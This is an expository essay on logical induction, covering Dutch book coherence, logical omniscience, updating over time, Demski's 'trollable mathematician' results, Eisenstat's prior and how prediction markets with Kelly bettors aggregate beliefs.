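# Logical Induction and Coherent Probabilities over Time

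## Betting odds, coherence and uncertainty about logic

Logical induction is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revise those probabilities as proofs come in. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set it out in *Logical Induction* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. The theory treats a probability as a price at which a reasoner will trade, and judges the reasoner by how much money other people could make from those prices. Philosophers had already been judging beliefs by bets for some ninety years, but they assumed a reasoner with unlimited time to think, which causes a problem when the uncertainty is about logic.

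Most people have no idea whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A probability of about 10% sounds sensible, since there are ten possible digits, but the digit isn't random, and a laptop can compute it in about a second.

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish logical uncertainty from the more familiar empirical kind by imagining a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Suppose someone knows exactly which program the computer runs. She may still be unsure of the output because she did not see the input, which might depend on a coin toss. This is *empirical* uncertainty, and she can't resolve it by thinking alone. She has to observe the input and then apply Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. She may also be unsure because she has not worked out what the program does, which might be to compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is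 even or odd. This is *logical* uncertainty, and she can resolve it just by thinking.

Mathematicians constantly face logical uncertainty. For example, nobody has proved the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. When Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to trust the conjecture more. Textbook probability theory doesn't determine how much more to trust it, and the reason lies in the argument philosophers use to recommend probabilities.

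### Probabilities as prices

A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which she would be equally happy to buy or sell the share. In a simple example from the philosopher Alan Hajek, a person who thinks heads has probability ½ values a $1 bet on heads at 50 cents. If a share costs q dollars, the buyer gains 1 − q dollars when the sentence is true and loses q dollars when it is false.

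Suppose a reasoner prices a sentence A and its negation, not-A, at 60 cents each. A bookie sells her one share of each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so she collects $1 and loses 20 cents either way. If she prices them at 40 cents each, the bookie buys both shares from her for 80 cents and she owes him $1, so she again loses 20 cents. She avoids a guaranteed loss only if the two prices add up to $1.

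A set of bets like this, each acceptable at the reasoner's own odds, that together lose her money however things turn out, is a *Dutch book*. The name comes from professional bookmakers, according to Lehman's *On confirmation and rational betting* (1955). There is a Dutch book for every way of breaking the basic laws of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the recipes. With prices filled in, they look like this:

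| Law of probability | Prices that break it | What the bookie does | What the reasoner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probability is below 0 | A at minus 5 cents | Takes a share of A, and 5 cents with it | 5 cents if A is false, $1.05 if A is true |
| A logical truth has probability 1 | "A or not-A" at 90 cents | Buys the share | 10 cents |
| If A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of theirs | A at 30 cents, B at 30 cents, "A or B" at 50 cents | Sells her A and B, buys "A or B" from her | 10 cents |

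In the last row, let A be "the digit is a 7" and B be "the digit is a 3". The reasoner pays 60 cents for two shares and sells a third to the bookie for 50 cents. If the digit is a 7 or a 3, one of her shares pays her $1, and she owes the bookie $1 on the share she sold him. If it is any other digit, no share pays. Either way, she loses 10 cents. Each bet looks fair to her because its expected value is zero by her own probabilities, and the loss appears only when the three bets are added up.

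It follows from these rules that if A implies B, A cannot be more probable than B. This rule matters most for what comes later. Suppose she prices A at 70 cents and B at 50. The bookie sells her A and buys B from her, leaving her down 20 cents. She could recover the money only if A were true and B false, which is impossible.

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher at Cambridge, mentioned the danger of such bets almost in passing in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, built a theory of probability on the idea and called degrees of belief *coherent* if no Dutch book can be made against them. Coherent probabilities obey the laws of probability across all sentences at once.

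A bookie cannot guarantee a loss for someone whose betting prices obey the laws of probability. If he could, the threat of a sure loss would be no reason to obey them. Lehman and John Kemeny proved this result independently in 1955, for finite sets of bets. When coherent prices are used as probabilities, every bet at those prices has an expected value of zero, so any finite collection of them does too. The total therefore cannot be negative in every possible case, because its expected value would then be negative.

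The Dutch book argument proves less about belief than its early admirers hoped. Nobody has to bet, and a bookie might take the wrong side by mistake, in which case the incoherent reasoner is certain to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might take either of two $2 bets but reasonably refuse to take both. Many philosophers therefore read the Dutch book as a dramatic illustration of an existing defect, which is that the reasoner values the same thing differently under different descriptions. That reading still assumes a fairly simple connection between people's beliefs and how they value bets.

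The objections are much weaker when a person has to post prices, has to trade at them with anyone, and faces opponents who want her money. She should then post coherent prices if she can. Logical induction puts its reasoner in that position, so the betting argument applies to the reasoner whether or not every incoherent person is irrational.

### Why coherence requires knowing every theorem

Whether she *can* is another matter, and to see why takes a little logic.

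Logicians write arithmetic in a formal language with symbols for zero, "the next number", plus, times, equals, "and", "or", "not", "if … then" and "for every". A *sentence* is a complete claim in that language. *Axioms* are sentences that serve as a theory's starting assumptions. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule, such as the rule that derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A *theorem* is the last sentence of a proof. Checking a proof requires no insight, so a machine can do it.

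*Peano arithmetic* is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few of the axioms specify how addition and multiplication work. The others express mathematical induction, the principle that if 0 has some property, and the next number after any number with the property also has it, then every number has it. The language of Peano arithmetic can also express claims about the digits of pi, or about what a given computer program outputs on a given input. If a program finishes and gives an answer, Peano arithmetic proves that it gives that answer.

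Suppose a coherent reasoner is certain of the axioms, and let the sentence φ (the Greek letter phi) be a theorem. The proof of φ is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms. Since the reasoner is certain of each one, it must also be certain of the sentence that joins them with "and", which implies φ. A sentence must be at least as probable as any sentence that implies it, so the reasoner must already give φ probability 1, whether or not anybody has found the proof.

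Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the 87,653rd digit of pi. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If it is something else, she has to give the claim that it is a 7 probability 0. Either way, she can't give the claim the sensible-sounding probability of 10%. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*.

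A bookie can take money from the reasoner if he knows one arithmetic fact that she doesn't. Suppose she posts a price of 10 cents for a share that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. The bookie runs a program to compute the digit. If it is a 7, he buys a share and she loses 90 cents. If not, he sells her a worthless share for 10 cents.

It may seem unfair to blame her for that, since a bookie who had peeked at a coin could also win for certain, and nobody would then call her prices incoherent. The usual reply is that the coin could have landed the other way, while the digit could not have been different. That reply is correct, but it depends on what counts as a "certain" loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a sure loss has to be one that somebody can foresee on present knowledge, a reasoner who puts a positive price on a hidden falsehood does not face one. Logical omniscience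 follows only if losses count as certain even when nobody can foresee them.

Suppose someone knows that a sentence is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood but has no idea which. The only prices that might save her from a sure loss are $0 and $1, so the betting argument seems to imply that she should guess between them. A price of 50 cents guarantees a loss, yet it reflects what she knows far better. Similarly, suppose someone has good but incomplete evidence for Fermat's Last Theorem and has not heard that Andrew Wiles proved it. It would be odd to call her less rational than a person who ignores the evidence and declines to have an opinion.

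One response is that coherence binds only ideal reasoners, who have unlimited time. Another is that coherence is one ideal among several, and a sensible person sometimes sacrifices it for another. Neither gives a limited reasoner a way to set betting prices. The statistician I. J. Good had seen the problem by 1950, and some later authors, including the philosopher Ian Hacking, applied the rule about implication only once the reasoner has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof is found.

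A bookie can still exploit someone who is required to be certain only about *tautologies*, the sentences that are true purely because of how "and", "or" and "not" work. "If Socrates is wise, then something is wise" is not a tautology in that narrow sense, but anyone who bets against it will lose. Meeting this weaker requirement takes less computation, but it can still take a lot, as the arithmetic below shows.

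### Limits on proof and on computing

Could a big enough computer simply be coherent? It could not, and the reason goes back to Kurt Gödel.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. If a consistent theory includes basic arithmetic and a computer program can list its axioms, then some sentence is *undecidable* in that theory, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute it. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, in the stronger form that J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936. Adding the undecidable sentence as an axiom still leaves other sentences undecidable, because the theorem also applies to the enlarged theory. One example of an undecidable sentence is the one that expresses the consistency of Peano arithmetic. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this sentence if it is consistent. It cannot refute the sentence either,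 given that its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers.

No program, however fast or however much memory it has, can output an exact, coherent price for every sentence while pricing each axiom of Peano arithmetic at $1. If one could, a second program could use those prices to go down a list of all sentences and build up a collection, starting from nothing. At each sentence φ, it would get the price of the claim that φ and everything in the collection so far are true together. If that price is above zero, it would add φ. If it is zero, it would add not-φ. By the law about sums, at least one of the two choices always keeps the price of the whole collection above zero, so the collection would never contradict itself. It would include every axiom, because the negation of an axiom has price zero. The result would be a consistent, computable extension of Peano arithmetic with no undecidable sentences,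 which Gödel and Rosser showed cannot exist.

Computing time is a separate obstacle, and it arises much earlier. To check by brute force whether a sentence is a tautology, one goes through every way of making its basic parts true or false. With 100 parts that is 2¹⁰⁰ cases, about a 1 followed by thirty zeros. Computer scientists roughly separate practical procedures from impractical ones by whether they run in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size n of the problem, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n³ is only a million. A procedure that takes n⁵⁰ steps also counts as polynomial and is hopeless in practice, but the test does exclude procedures whose steps grow as fast as 2ⁿ. Nobody has found a polynomial-time way to recognise tautologies, and most computer scientists suspect that there is none. So even the weaker demand, certainty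 about tautologies and nothing else, may be out of reach for any reasoner with realistic computing resources.

### A reasoner who is still thinking

A limited reasoner can change her mind, which gives her one advantage over the figure in the classical argument. She can adjust her prices as each new theorem arrives, and might hope to become coherent eventually, with her prices converging to values that obey all the laws of probability.

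Coherence in the long run is too weak a requirement on its own. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a slow program that takes the number 7 as input and eventually produces an output. A reasoner could price the claim that the output is 0 and the claim that it is 1 at $1 each for years, correct herself on the day the program finishes, and still count as coherent in the long run. A sensible reasoner would notice early on that the two claims exclude each other and keep the sum of their prices at or below $1, even without knowing the output. Similarly, no existing computer could reach the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, but a reasoner who was almost sure, without grounds, that it is a 9 would seem unreasonable long before anyone could prove her wrong.

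No computer can keep its probabilities fully coherent at every step, and requiring coherence only in the limit allows them to be nonsense on any given day. Garrabrant and colleagues found a middle way by limiting the bookie to betting strategies that run in polynomial time. But when the reasoner revises her prices, the bookie can also exploit the changes by buying on one day and selling on another. She needs a standard she can meet each day while proofs are still coming in.

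## Keeping probabilities coherent as beliefs change

Philosophers first asked what coherence over time requires in cases of ordinary evidence, such as the result of a medical test. In 1967 Ian Hacking pointed out that the laws of probability constrain the probabilities a reasoner assigns at one time, but don't determine how she should revise them when she learns something.

Let E be "the test comes back positive" and H be "the patient has the disease". The *conditional probability* of H given E, written P(H | E), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of E. Suppose P(E) is 0.5 and P(H and E) is 0.3, so P(H | E) is 0.6. If the test comes back positive, it seems natural to move the price of H to 60 cents. This is called *conditioning*, and it is the usual way to apply Bayes' theorem. But a reasoner could move the price to 50 cents and adjust her other prices to fit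 without breaking any law of probability, because her old prices were coherent with each other and her new ones are too.

### A sure loss over two days

David Lewis found a betting argument for conditioning in the early 1970s, and Paul Teller published it. In this argument, a bookie trades with the reasoner on two different days. He knows how she plans to revise her prices but knows no more than she does about the test or the disease.

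Suppose she plans to price H at 50 cents if the test is positive. On the first day the bookie sells her three things at her own prices: a share of "H and E" for 30 cents, six-tenths of a share of not-E for 30 cents, and a tenth of a share of E for 5 cents. She pays 65 cents in all. If the test is negative, he does nothing more. If it is positive, he buys a share of H from her at her new price of 50 cents. She can cover that share with her share of "H and E", because the two pay the same once E is true.

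| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| She pays on the first day | −65 cents | −65 cents |
| Her six-tenths of a share of not-E | 0 | +60 cents |
| Her tenth of a share of E | +10 cents | 0 |
| She sells H on the second day | +50 cents | no trade |
| Total | −5 cents | −5 cents |

The 5-cent loss is the gap between 0.6 and 0.5, multiplied by the probability of E. If she planned a price of 70 cents, the bookie would still sell her the tenth of a share of E but reverse all the other trades, and she would again lose 5 cents either way. She avoids a sure loss only if her planned price equals P(H | E). Conditioning does prevent a sure loss, because every trade she might make then has an expected value of zero under her current probabilities.

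The argument assumes that she will learn for certain whether E is true and will learn nothing else that bears on H. It also assumes that she has a plan, because otherwise the bookie wouldn't know on the first day whether to buy or sell.

### Reflection, and learning without certainty

Often the reasoner doesn't come to know any sentence for certain. Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*, from a 1984 paper, relates today's price directly to tomorrow's. Supposing that she will price A at 70 cents tomorrow, she should price it at 70 cents today. In symbols, P_today(A | P_tomorrow(A) = r) = r. Her price today must therefore equal the average of the prices she thinks possible tomorrow, weighted by how probable she thinks each is.

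Suppose she thinks tomorrow's price of A will be either 70 or 30 cents, with equal probability, but she posts 60 cents today instead of 50. The bookie sells her a share of A for 60 cents. He also buys a side bet from her for 20 cents, which pays him 40 cents if tomorrow's price is 70 cents. Tomorrow he buys A back at the new price. If that price is 70 cents, she gains 10 cents on A but loses 20 on the side bet. If it is 30 cents, she loses 30 cents on A and gains 20 on the side bet. Either way, she loses 10 cents overall.

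Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher most associated with this kind of learning, held that probabilities need not rest on anything certain, a position known as *radical probabilism*. In his best-known example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green. She can't put what she saw into a sentence that she is now sure of, so she has nothing to condition on.

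Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, *probability kinematics*. Suppose she gives the cloth a 0.9 chance of selling if it is green and 0.2 if it isn't, and the glimpse moves her probability of green from 0.5 to 0.7. She keeps the 0.9 and the 0.2 but weights them by her new probabilities of green and not green. Her probability of a sale rises from 0.55 to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, which is 0.69. Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which the probability of green becomes 1 or 0.

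Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, started from a market without probabilities. Today apples cost $1 and oranges $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. A trader sells one orange today for delivery tomorrow, buys two apples, and keeps the remaining dollar. At worst, apples and oranges trade one for one tomorrow, so she can swap one apple for the orange she owes and eat the other. Traders can make a guaranteed profit like this unless today's prices are a weighted combination of tomorrow's possible prices, with no negative weights. When the goods are shares that pay $1 or nothing, and a dollar tomorrow is worth a dollar today, the weights add up to 1 and the combination is an average.

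The static Dutch book from the previous section is then the special case in which the bets pay out tomorrow. Skyrms noted that this adds the strong assumption that the bets will eventually pay out. He mentioned intuitionists, who may not accept that every mathematical question already has an answer, and whose coherent prices need not obey the classical laws. A share of an undecidable sentence raises a similar worry, because no proof will ever settle the sentence.

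Skyrms also recovered the reflection principle by letting traders buy and sell shares in tomorrow's prices. One share pays $1 if tomorrow's price of A is 70 cents and A is true. Another pays $1 if tomorrow's price of A is 70 cents, whether or not A is true. If tomorrow's price is something else, both are worthless. If it is 70 cents, the first will be worth 70 cents tomorrow and the second $1. Today's prices for the two must therefore have the same ratio, which is the conditional probability in van Fraassen's principle.

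Coherence requires the reasoner to revise by Jeffrey's rule if we assume that she will learn the true colour of the cloth the day after tomorrow and that the glimpse tells her only about the colour. Without these assumptions, coherence doesn't require it. Following the rule also doesn't guarantee that she avoids losses. Someone who plans to raise her probability of green from 0.5 to 0.7 however the cloth looks follows the rule perfectly and still loses money, because 0.5 isn't the average of the probabilities she expects to have after the glimpse.

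If a coherent reasoner sets prices every day forever, with all bets settled at the end, her prices for a sentence form a *martingale*, which means that each day the expected value of the next price is the current price. Under some standard assumptions about infinite collections of bets, a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges with probability 1, so she is sure that her price for any sentence will converge. But that probability is her own, so the guarantee doesn't cover any course of events to which she gave probability zero.

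### Is a loss over time irrational?

David Christensen argued in 1991 that a person need not be irrational just because a bookie can exploit changes in her probabilities over time. If a husband prices a share at 60 cents and his wife prices it at 50, a bookie can sell to him and buy from her, leaving the household 10 cents poorer for certain. Neither spouse has made a mistake, since two people can reasonably disagree. Christensen questioned why a person and her later self should be held to a stricter standard.

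Christensen also imagined a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who knows she will take it tonight expects to assign a high probability to "I can fly" tomorrow. The reflection principle implies that she should assign it a high probability now, which is absurd. Forgetting causes a similar problem. She is certain today of what she had for lunch but knows she won't be in a year, so the principle implies that she should be less certain now.

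These cases count more against reflection than against conditioning. In the medical test example, the reasoner settles on her plan on the first day, when her prices also imply that H is worth 60 cents if E is true. She values one thing at two prices at once, which is the defect that the static Dutch book is supposed to illustrate. The woman with the drug has no plan that she approves of. She expects her judgment to go wrong and discounts it accordingly. Reflection is more plausible when restricted to changes that the reasoner regards as learning, and neither the drug nor the forgotten lunch is a counterexample to that version.

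A gambler who looks ahead can see the trap and refuse the first trade, but a reasoner who must trade with anyone can't refuse. Christensen's married couple is also a poor model of this reasoner, because she has only one pool of money.

### When the news is a proof

A fully coherent reasoner can't learn from a proof by conditioning, because she already gives every theorem probability 1 and conditioning on a theorem changes nothing. Anyone who learns mathematics therefore has to start out less than fully coherent.

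I. J. Good accepted that probabilities may change through thinking alone. He later called such probabilities *dynamic*, giving the example of a chess computer whose estimate of its chances changes as it searches, although no piece has moved. Good and Hacking proposed a weakened coherence in which the rule about implication applies only once someone has found a proof. The philosopher Ellery Eells was among its critics. The weakened rule demands little. Suppose a reasoner prices A at 90 cents and B at 10 cents, and then finds a proof that A implies B. She must now change at least one price, but the rule lets her raise B to 90 cents, lower A to 10, or move both to 50.

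In a 2004 paper on reasoning with limited resources, Haim Gaifman sketched another approach, a rigorous way to assign probabilities to arithmetical statements for a reasoner with limited deductive capacity. Roughly, the reasoner's probabilities need to be coherent only across the sentences and inferences available to her, which vary with the context.

Conditioning gives a definite answer if she treats "A implies B" as another sentence that might be false. If she regarded A and B as independent, the case where A is true and B is false had probability 0.81, and the proof rules it out. Rescaling the remaining probabilities lowers A to about 47 cents and raises B to about 53. This looks like ordinary Bayesian learning applied to mathematics, and the Lewis–Teller argument supports it, but it has a serious flaw.

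### Misleading a mathematician with true theorems

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the flaw. A "troll" chooses which theorems to prove to a reasoner and in what order, but never lies. For a wide range of sentences not yet proved or disproved, he can push the reasoner's probability as close to 0 or 1 as he likes, then back again, as often as he likes.

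The simplest version, whose proof is mainly due to Scott Garrabrant, makes these assumptions:

- A program can compute the reasoner's probabilities.
- They respect "and", "or" and "not".
- No theorem of Peano arithmetic has probability 0.
- When she sees a proof of a theorem, she conditions on that theorem.

Let x be any sentence whose probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The troll first looks for a theorem t with P(t | x) ≤ ½. Such a theorem must exist. If P(t | x) were above ½ for every theorem t, it would be below ½ for every sentence that the axioms refute, because the negation of a refutable sentence is a theorem. A program could then compute P(· | x) for any sentence and answer "yes" if the result is above ½ and "no" otherwise. It would always finish and would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which logicians have proved no program can do.

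Next the troll shows her a proof of "if x then t". This is a theorem because t is a theorem, and any statement implies a theorem. Suppose x has probability 0.5, and t has probability 0.4 given x. Her probability divides into 0.2 for "x and t", 0.3 for "x and not-t", and 0.5 for "not-x". The proof rules out only "x and not-t", so the probability of x falls to 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 29%.

Each step at least halves the odds of x against not-x. She still meets all the assumptions afterwards, so the troll can look for another theorem and do it again. Ten steps turn even odds into 1 to 1,024 or lower. To raise the odds of x instead, he does the same to not-x.

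The effect depends on which theorems the troll leaves out. If he proved both "if x then t" and "if not-x then t", the two together would be equivalent to t, and the one-sided drop in x's probability might disappear. A reader of *All Mathematicians are Trollable* suggested that a theorem-prover that always supplied the second implication might keep the probability within a tolerable range.

A respectable version of this reasoning occurs in mathematics. The axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, implies that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Demski observes that learning this may reduce a person's belief in the axiom. That seems fair for one surprising consequence, but the troll keeps supplying them forever, which he can do because no computable reasoner recognises every theorem.

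These endless swings don't contradict the result that a coherent reasoner's prices converge, because that result allows exceptions of probability zero. Before the troll shows her "if x then t", she gives at least half of x's probability to that implication being false. Every large swing therefore surprises her, and her original prices give probability zero to an endless run of such surprises.

Demski's main theorem covers a subtler reasoner, who conditions on the claim that t is provable instead of on t itself. Demski had hoped that such a reasoner would revise her beliefs in a way her earlier self would endorse, much as in the Lewis–Teller argument. The theorem requires her probabilities to be computable, to give no theorem probability 0, and to respect GLS, a logic of provability that includes the principle that whatever is provable is true. The troll can then push x down if she is uncertain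 whether the axioms refute x, and push x up if she is uncertain whether they prove it. Given any sequence of proofs, the troll can insert extra ones so that her probabilities for some sentences keep coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 forever.

The troll can make her probability waver forever only if the sentence is undecidable, but can also make her badly wrong about a sentence that someone later proves. Demski worried less about malicious outsiders than about mathematicians who mislead themselves in the same way through an unlucky choice of what to prove next.

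He hoped at first that a troll might need more computing power than its victim. In *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, he sketched reasons to think trolling is fairly easy, since a weaker troll can still succeed with theorems that reduce the odds by less than half. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he went further and called GLS a highly questionable model of bounded rationality.

### Eisenstat's prior

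Another solution is to consider how the proofs are chosen. Someone shown only blue balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether a friend picked them at random or looked for blue ones. Sam Eisenstat found a *prior*, a starting set of probabilities, that uses a very simple form of this idea. Demski presented it in *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

Every sentence φ has a weight μ(φ) above zero, and the weights add up to 1. An imaginary source announces sentences one at a time, drawing them at random according to these weights and discarding any that contradict earlier announcements by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone. The reasoner's probability for x is the chance that the source ever announces x. When someone proves a theorem t, the reasoner conditions on "the next announcement was t". Garrabrant's version of the trolling theorem assumes that she conditions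 only on t being true, and Eisenstat dropped this assumption.

As long as the announcements leave x open, the source draws x next with a chance of at least μ(x), and not-x with a chance of at least μ(not-x). So the probability of x stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(not-x), whatever the troll proves. He can still lower it within that range. For example, after he proves "if x then t", drawing not-t would also rule out x. But the sentences that would rule out x if drawn have a total weight of at most 1 − μ(x), and he can't increase that limit.

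Her probabilities also converge, whatever the order of the proofs. Suppose μ(x) is 0.01. Choose a finite set of sentences that includes x and leaves a total weight below 0.0001 outside it. While x remains open, the imagined source is more than 99% likely to draw x before it draws any sentence from outside the set, so new theorems about outside sentences can hardly affect the probability of x. The sentences in the set have only finitely many combinations of true and false, so by some day the proofs have excluded every combination they ever will. After that, the probability of x barely moves, and choosing a larger set makes the remaining movement as small as one likes.

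The reasoner's limiting probabilities depend on which sentences she eventually sees proved, not on the order in which she sees them. If she sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, they are fully coherent. A program can compute her probabilities on any day to any desired accuracy, though checking by brute force for contradictions in how sentences combine with "and", "or" and "not" takes exponential time.

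The reasoner calculates as if proofs arrived at random, but the bounds hold even if a troll deliberately chooses which proofs she sees. The drawback of this assumption is that she never learns from the pattern of announcements. After a thousand theorems that are all evidence against x, she still expects the next one to be drawn using the same fixed weights. She also expects the source to settle every sentence eventually, including the undecidable ones.

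A commenter on Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn account of the result, noticed a weakness in the bounds. Because the weights add up to 1, fewer than 100 sentences can have a weight above 1%. For all the others, the bounds allow probabilities to swing between 1% and 99%. Another commenter correctly replied that the swings must eventually die down, but the proof of convergence doesn't give a time by which they will.

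Demski still called logical induction the "gold standard" for uncertainty about logic. A logical inductor also converges under any order of proofs, but it gets its probabilities from prices in a market of competing traders rather than by conditioning on each theorem.

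## How a betting market aggregates beliefs and learns

In a *prediction market*, people trade shares in future events, such as a candidate's victory in an election. The price of a share again serves as a probability, but it results from many people's trades and may not match what any of them believes. How the price relates to their beliefs depends on how much each person bets.

Suppose a share that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, and Ann, who has $50, thinks the event has an 80% chance of happening. She makes the most money on average by spending the whole $50, but if she keeps doing that she will almost certainly go broke. If she bets $1 every time, she stays solvent, but her bets don't grow with her wealth. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published a rule that falls between these two. A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of her wealth that maximises the expected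 logarithm of her wealth. If her probability p is above the price m, that fraction is (p − m)/(1 − m), so Ann stakes half of her money. If p is below m, she bets against the event and stakes (m − p)/m. Over a long run of bets, a Kelly bettor is practically certain to end up richer than an otherwise identical person who bets differently.

### How the price forms

In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock analyzed a market where everyone bets this way. They assumed that bettors take the price as given and don't infer from it what others know.

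Suppose Ben also has $50 and thinks the event has a 40% chance. An auctioneer calls out prices until Ann wants to buy exactly as many shares as Ben wants to sell. If Ben sells a share for 60 cents, he risks losing 40 cents, because he may have to pay the buyer $1.

| Price called | Ann stakes | Shares she wants to buy | Ben stakes | Shares he wants to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | $30.00 | 60 | $10.00 | 20 |
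| 60 cents | $25.00 | 41.7 | $16.67 | 41.7 |
| 70 cents | $16.67 | 23.8 | $21.43 | 71.4 |

They trade at 60 cents, which is the average of their beliefs. In general, the price is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by wealth. If Ann had $75 and Ben $25, the price would be 70 cents.

### Wealth as Bayesian weight

If the event happens, Ann has $66.67 and Ben has $33.33. If it doesn't, Ann has $25 and Ben has $75. Each bettor's new wealth equals their old wealth times the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, divided by the market's probability for that outcome.

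That is Bayes' theorem with money in place of probability. Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and one gives the event a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4, so its overall probability is 0.6. After the event happens, the first hypothesis has probability 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or two thirds, and the second has one third. These are also Ann's and Ben's shares of the money. If they now bet on another event of the same kind, with the same beliefs as before, the price will be about 67 cents because Ann has more money to bet with.

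Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated a market of 100 such bettors, who started with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs spread at random between 0 and 1. The event had a true probability of 0.5 in each of 150 rounds. The price closely followed the proportion of rounds so far in which the event had happened. After 15 rounds the event had happened 10 times, and the richest bettors had beliefs near two thirds. The spread of wealth almost exactly matched the probabilities of a Bayesian who had at first thought every frequency equally likely.

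The market also does nearly as well as its best member, even when none of the bettors is right about the true frequency. To measure this, charge a forecaster ln(1/p) whenever something happens to which she gave probability p, where ln is the natural logarithm. This charge is her *log loss*. It is zero if she was certain and right, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. Let L be the market's total log loss over any number of events, Lᵢ the total for bettor i, and wᵢ the share of all the money that bettor i had at the start. Then

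L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

Multiplying together the changes in bettor i's wealth from every event gives a final share of the money equal to wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ). This share can't exceed 1, so taking logarithms gives the bound L − Lᵢ ≤ ln(1/wᵢ). With 100 equally rich bettors, the market's total loss exceeds the best bettor's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, which is less than 0.005 per event over a thousand events.

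The bound holds however the events come about, even if an opponent chooses each outcome to make the market do badly, much as Demski's troll chooses which theorems to prove. But the bound is only relative to the bettors, so if they all forecast badly, the market may too. It also requires somebody to settle each event so that money can change hands.

Many gamblers think the full Kelly stake is too risky, so they bet a fixed fraction of it, such as a fifth. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that a gambler who stakes a fifth bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is one fifth her own opinion and four fifths the market price. Deferring that much to the market can be sensible, since in one online sports contest the plain average of everyone's forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. But when all 100 bettors in a simulation staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating.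 It tracked a frequency in which each event's weight fell by about 4% each round.

### Does the price equal the average belief?

Suppose Ann and Ben care only about their expected winnings, so each stakes all $50. At 60 cents a share, Ann wants to buy 83 shares and Ben wants to sell 125. The amounts they want to trade match only at 50 cents, although their average belief is still 60%. After one event, one of them has all the money, and the other is out of the market for good because of a single unlucky outcome.

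The economist Charles Manski turned this case into a general objection. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004), he complained that researchers called prices "market probabilities" without a theory of how markets combine opinions. He considered a large population of traders who stake everything they have, with budgets unrelated to their beliefs. If the price is 75 cents, a bet on the event costs three times as much as a bet against it, so the two sides match only if three times as much money backs the event. So 75% of the traders must think the event more than 75% likely, but their average belief could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. It is near the bottom if three quarters of them are just above 75% and the rest think the event practically impossible, and near the top if three quarters are practically certain of the event and the rest are just below 75%.

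Manski's example was a contract on the removal of Saddam Hussein by June 2003, which traded at 75 cents in October 2002. He suggested that asking people what they expect might work better than inferring it from market prices.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to Manski that people who dislike risk don't stake everything. If people value money logarithmically, which is the same as following Kelly's rule, the price equals their average belief, provided that wealth and belief are unrelated. For other plausible attitudes to risk, Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated that the price was usually within one percentage point of the average belief when beliefs were spread evenly over a range of 10 points. They concluded that Manski had picked the worst case.

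Wolfers and Zitzewitz's field evidence is suggestive but indirect. On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a share in George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and about 62% of people polled thought he was the likelier winner. They tried several assumptions about attitudes to risk and the spread of beliefs, and every combination that fitted both numbers put the average belief between 54% and 59%. They acknowledged that this is a fairly easy test, because prices near 50 cents tend to be close to the average belief.

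Wolfers and Zitzewitz also had 1.4 million forecasts of American football games from a free contest. Market prices stayed close to the contestants' average forecast, and where the two differed, the price was further from 50 cents. Traders who stake everything should instead push the price closer to 50 cents than the average forecast. But the contestants weren't the people trading in the market, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz left out about 40% of the contestants for giving too many forecasts of exactly 0 or 1, though they report that this made little difference.

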